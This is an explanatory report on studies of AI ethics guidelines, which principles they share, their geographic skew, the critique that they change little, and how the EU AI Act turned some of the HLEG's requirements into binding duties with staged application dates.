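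The 84 documents are also not fully independent of each other. They include three successive reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, two documents each from IBM, Microsoft and Intel, and two versions of the same IEEE text. They also include the EU guidelines, the AI4People framework the guidelines started from, and two of that framework's sources, the Asilomar principles and the Partnership on AI's tenets. The study counts each of these four related texts separately.

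Part of the geographic skew comes from the search. The researchers acknowledge a possible bias towards English. All six Google phrases were English and all five eligible languages are European, so a Chinese or Brazilian document could enter only in translation. But the skew is probably also real, because larger collections have it too:

- Ienca and Vayena also accepted Spanish and Dutch documents. They found three from China and one each from Russia and Mexico, but still none from a South American or African country. The United States and the United Kingdom again supplied 40%.
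- AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), a database to which many outside contributors added entries, listed 173 guidelines. The overwhelming majority came from Europe and the United States.
- *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200 documents. According to Architecture and Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI*, 34.5% came from North America, 31.5% from Western Europe and 11.5% from Asia. South America, Africa and Oceania together had less than 4.5%.

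Most of the guidelines came from rich countries, which isn't surprising, since most AI development was taking place there. Jobin told Science Business she was concerned that regions without principles of their own might be ignored once regulations and treaties appeared. "We cannot just ask everyone to take it once it's all decided," she said. She acknowledged that some developing countries had taken part in drafting through international organisations. Brazil, for example, signed the OECD text, and India and South Africa supported the G20's, but the 2019 corpus includes only one document from India and none from Brazil or South Africa.

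## Do other studies find the same agreement, and what is it worth?

Other comparisons of AI guidelines find much the same popular principles as Jobin, Ienca and Vayena did, with fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency near the top of most of them. They differ on which principles form the core, mostly because they count in different ways. It is harder to say whether the agreement has changed anything. The best test so far is the EU AI Act, since it turned some of the HLEG's key requirements into legal duties and left others voluntary.

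### Hagendorff's count of 21 guidelines

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, used a smaller and more selective sample than Jobin and colleagues. He picked 21 guidelines that he considered relevant to the international debate, leaving out most company policies and most documents about a single country. He marked an issue as present if a document discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph. For very short documents a brief mention was enough. These are the nine issues at the top of his table, with his marks for the EU text, the OECD text and the Beijing AI Principles, a Chinese document of May 2019:

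| Issue | Documents (of 21) | EU | OECD | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency, openness | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety, cybersecurity | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common good, sustainability, well-being | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight, control, auditing | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
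| Explainability | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |

Seventeen of 21 is 81%, the same share that Jobin and colleagues found for justice and fairness. Privacy is much more common here than in their study, where its share was 56%.

Of the 22 issues in the table, Hagendorff credits the EU text with nine and the OECD's with twelve. Clarke had ranked the EU text above the OECD's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two men did not assess the same texts.

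Hagendorff coded the December 2018 consultation draft, which is the version in his reference list. That draft had no requirement of societal and environmental well-being, which probably explains most of the blank under common good, sustainability and well-being. It doesn't explain all of it, because the draft did discuss sustainability under its principle of beneficence. The blank would be wrong for the final text, which includes the requirement.

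Hagendorff gives the length of the OECD text as 3,249 words, far more than the five principles fill, so he evidently coded the whole Recommendation, including its advice to governments. The OECD's mark for the future of employment probably comes from that advice. Clarke had scored only the five principles. Hagendorff gives the OECD no mark for explainability, although the word is in the name of one of the principles.

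His list of omissions has a similar problem. He writes that none of the guidelines discusses machine consciousness or the danger of a malevolent general AI, but the December draft raised conscious machines and self-improving AI. Other examples are more convincing. Only one of the 21 documents covers the hidden harms of AI, such as energy use and badly paid data labelling, and only two cover whistleblower protection.

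Hagendorff's explanation is that guidelines favour problems with technical fixes. Software can measure bias in a model's decisions and cryptography can protect personal data, but no technical tool can raise data labellers' wages. More speculatively, he associates the emphasis on accountability, privacy and fairness with a male style of moral reasoning, noting that men made up 63% of the authors he could identify. His main counterexample is only one institute, the women-led AI Now Institute, which paid more attention to the social setting of AI.

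### How large is the common core?

*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, compares four reviews. One of them, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, covers the EU, OECD and G20 texts together, which the study by Jobin and colleagues could not do.

| Review | Core principles |
|---|---|
| AI4People (2018) | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability |
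| Hagendorff (2019) | Privacy, fairness, accountability |
| Jobin and colleagues (2019) | Transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy |
| Fjeld and colleagues (2020) | Transparency and explainability, privacy, fairness and non-discrimination, safety and security, accountability, human control of technology, professional responsibility, promotion of human values |

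Justice and fairness is the only principle on all four lists, but much of the difference between them comes from labels and thresholds. Accountability is in effect on all four too, since Jobin and colleagues count it under responsibility and AI4People includes it in explicability. Hagendorff named only the three issues at the top of his table. If he had set the threshold at half of the documents, as Jobin and colleagues did, he would have had seven, including transparency, safety and human oversight.

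Human oversight, the first of the EU's key requirements, is more typical than the 2019 study by Jobin and colleagues suggests. That study gave it no theme of its own, but Fjeld and colleagues did, and Rudschies and colleagues found it in 70% of their own sample. The environment remains a rare topic. People often asked Fjeld and colleagues why sustainability was missing from their themes, and they replied that the documents did not say enough about it.

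A core that rests on frequency also depends on who wrote the documents in the sample. Rudschies and colleagues coded 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019 and compared three groups of authors:

| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Experts (14) | Private sector (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 71% | 64% | 0% |
| Explainability | 93% | 86% | 50% |
| Accountability | 79% | 86% | 58% |
| Intelligibility | 64% | 71% | 25% |
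| Alignment of AI with human values | 93% | 29% | 50% |

Freedom appears in 19 of the 40 documents, just under half, so it would miss the core. Without the private sector, it appears in 19 of 28 and would be included. Five of the private documents do endorse human rights in general, which include freedom. But most private documents name privacy, another human right, separately, and none names freedom that way. The groups are so small that one document changes a share by seven or eight percentage points, but the gap on freedom is too large for that to matter. Rudschies and colleagues note that companies mostly name principles that have technical fixes or that the law already requires them to follow.

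Larger and later collections cover more documents, but they don't always add independent evidence. Ryan and Stahl, in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, analysed 91 guidelines. They took 82 from the 2019 study by Jobin and colleagues, began their coding with the HLEG's principles, and ended with the same eleven categories as that study. Their contribution was to collect the detailed advice under each category. The guidelines shared themes but varied in tone, from strict "must do" rules to recommendations that apply "if possible", and in length, from one page to more than 266.

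Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories, going far beyond the rich countries that dominate the other samples. They found 95 strategies and coded 74. Of these, 68 support the ethical use of AI and 71 support AI research. These figures are not comparable with the percentages for ethics guidelines, because a national strategy is mainly a plan for investment and policy. The strategies diverge on human rights goals, on public participation, and on principles such as diversity and inclusion. Notably, the strategies of EU countries match the EU's own strategy on regulation and economic aims but diverge from it on human-centred values.

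### The same words in Beijing

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by China's science ministry and the city government, published the Beijing AI Principles a month after the final EU guidelines. The 15 principles cover research and development, use, and governance. Hagendorff counts only 766 words in them, yet marks them as covering all nine issues in the first table above. The OECD principles get eight marks, and the December draft, which is more than twenty times as long as the Beijing text, gets seven. His lower bar for short documents probably raised the Beijing score. Even so, a count of this kind clearly cannot capture whatever differences there are between the Chinese and European approaches.

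A blog post from Queen Mary University of London compares the wording. The Beijing text shares the aims of doing good, serving humanity, controlling risks, and being responsible and inclusive, but it doesn't mention human rights, from which the EU guidelines derive their whole framework. In June 2019 the Chinese government supported the G20 text, which does mention human rights, so China accepted the phrase in a non-binding document even though the Chinese institute that wrote the Beijing text left it out.

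The post's test case is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them better or worse as a result. The HLEG called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI, while, according to the post, China was already using AI-based scoring. The post doesn't describe how the Chinese systems worked, so it provides little evidence about practice. But it does show that a shared vocabulary does little to settle which practices are acceptable. A government could defend scoring as good for "the overall wellbeing of the society", and its opponents could attack it as unfair and opaque, all in terms that appear in both texts. The EU eventually settled the matter for itself in the AI Act, which bans scoring by public or private bodies if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour.

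### The case that principles change little

Hagendorff asks whether ethics guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answers, "No, most often not." Part of his argument is that they are too vague. An engineer cannot work out from the word "justice" what to build, and the guidelines cover AI in general but seldom particular techniques. Only two of the 21 documents contain any technical explanation, and one of those, the December draft, has very little.

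Guidelines also lack enforcement. A company that breaks its own principles may damage its reputation or lose its membership of a professional body, but it usually faces no other penalty. Its developers work under pressure to release products quickly, and few have the training or the standing to raise ethical objections. Hagendorff also argues that industry guidelines discourage legislation by giving lawmakers the impression that companies can govern themselves. He names the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Google and Facebook, as an association that companies can point to when someone demands regulation.

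Brent Mittelstadt made a related criticism in 2019, which *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) summarises. The documents leave conflicts between principles unresolved, for example between transparency and privacy, and give no steps for turning a principle into a product. There is also little evidence that they have changed how developers design AI systems. According to the same paper, companies still treat ethics as an optional extra, after the technical work.

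The most direct evidence is an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), which Hagendorff cites. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical decisions, for instance about collecting user data or being honest with a customer. Some had seen the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and others had not. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario. Hagendorff concludes that the effect of such codes is almost zero, which is a fair summary of the experiment but too strong for guidelines in general. The participants saw a code and answered a survey. A company that makes its teams go through the HLEG's assessment list before a launch would be changing its procedures, and the experiment did not test that kind of change.

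The claim that principles delay law has weaker support. Hagendorff does not name a legislature that dropped a bill because companies had published principles. The EU adopted binding law five years after the guidelines. It might have done so sooner without them, but there is no way to check.

### What the AI Act took over

Defenders of the principles can reply that agreement on vocabulary is a step towards later rules. The AI Act of 2024 partly supports this. Its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the law but create no duties themselves, refer to the HLEG more than once. Under recital 7, as the European Commission reproduces it, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the EU guidelines into account.

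In recital 27, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union list all seven key requirements and call them "non-binding ethical principles". They explain six of them in a sentence each but do not explain accountability. They make fairness narrower than the HLEG did, since the unfair biases to avoid are those "prohibited by Union or national law". They describe the risk-based approach, not the guidelines, as the basis of the binding rules.

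Most of the binding duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The overlap with the seven requirements looks like this:

| Key requirement | Main binding duties | Voluntary, or a matter for other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight of high-risk systems; a ban on harmful manipulation | Oversight of most other systems |
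| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Robustness of most other systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of the data behind high-risk systems | Privacy, under existing data protection law |
| Transparency | Logs and instructions for high-risk systems; telling people that they are dealing with AI | Wider openness about how ordinary systems work |
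| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Detecting and correcting bias in the data of high-risk systems | Inclusive and diverse design |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Environmental sustainability |
| Accountability | Documentation and quality management for high-risk systems; fines | Further measures in codes of conduct |

Most of the HLEG's broader aims ended up in the last column. Under Article 95, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the EU's AI Office and the member states promote voluntary codes of conduct. These codes can draw on the EU guidelines and cover environmental sustainability. A recital in *Chapter X*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions, adds inclusive and diverse design. Legislators mostly made binding the requirements that an inspector can check in a file or a test, which fits Hagendorff's observation about technical fixes fairly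 well.

They also settled a particular case of a conflict that the HLEG had left to reasoned reflection. In the skin cancer example, the company had to record patients' skin colour to check for bias, which set fairness against privacy, two principles that the guidelines name. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, extends this permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems.

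The OECD contributed the AI Act's definition of an AI system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". The recital doesn't name the OECD, but the Act's wording is almost the same as the OECD's 2023 definition. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The main difference is that the Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the first half of its definition, while the OECD covers them in a separate sentence. This borrowing may matter more in practice than recital 27, because the definition determines which systems the law covers.

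### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The Omnibus, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 24 July 2026 in the EU's Official Journal, postponed the most important ones. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with an update from October 2026, gives these dates:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans, including the one on social scoring.
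- 2 August 2025: the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules.
- 2 December 2026: new bans on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse.
- 2 December 2027: the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit.
- 2 August 2028: the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products.

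In December 2026, more than seven years after the HLEG finished its text, the duties that most resemble its requirements do not yet apply. When they do, many systems already on the market will be exempt, because the AI Act covers older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. The exception is older systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

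One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Standards have to specify what counts as accurate or robust enough. The HLEG's assessment list left this open, because its questions had no pass mark. The critics were right that this is the hard part. A vague principle is still vague when it becomes a legal duty, but someone then has to work on making it specific.

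Most governments that endorsed similar principles did not turn them into binding law. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly preferred. The United States signed the OECD text on the same day as most EU countries and still has no comparable federal law. Agreement on principles therefore does not produce legislation by itself. In the EU, the Commission wanted a law and had the power to propose one, and the law then took much of its vocabulary from the principles.
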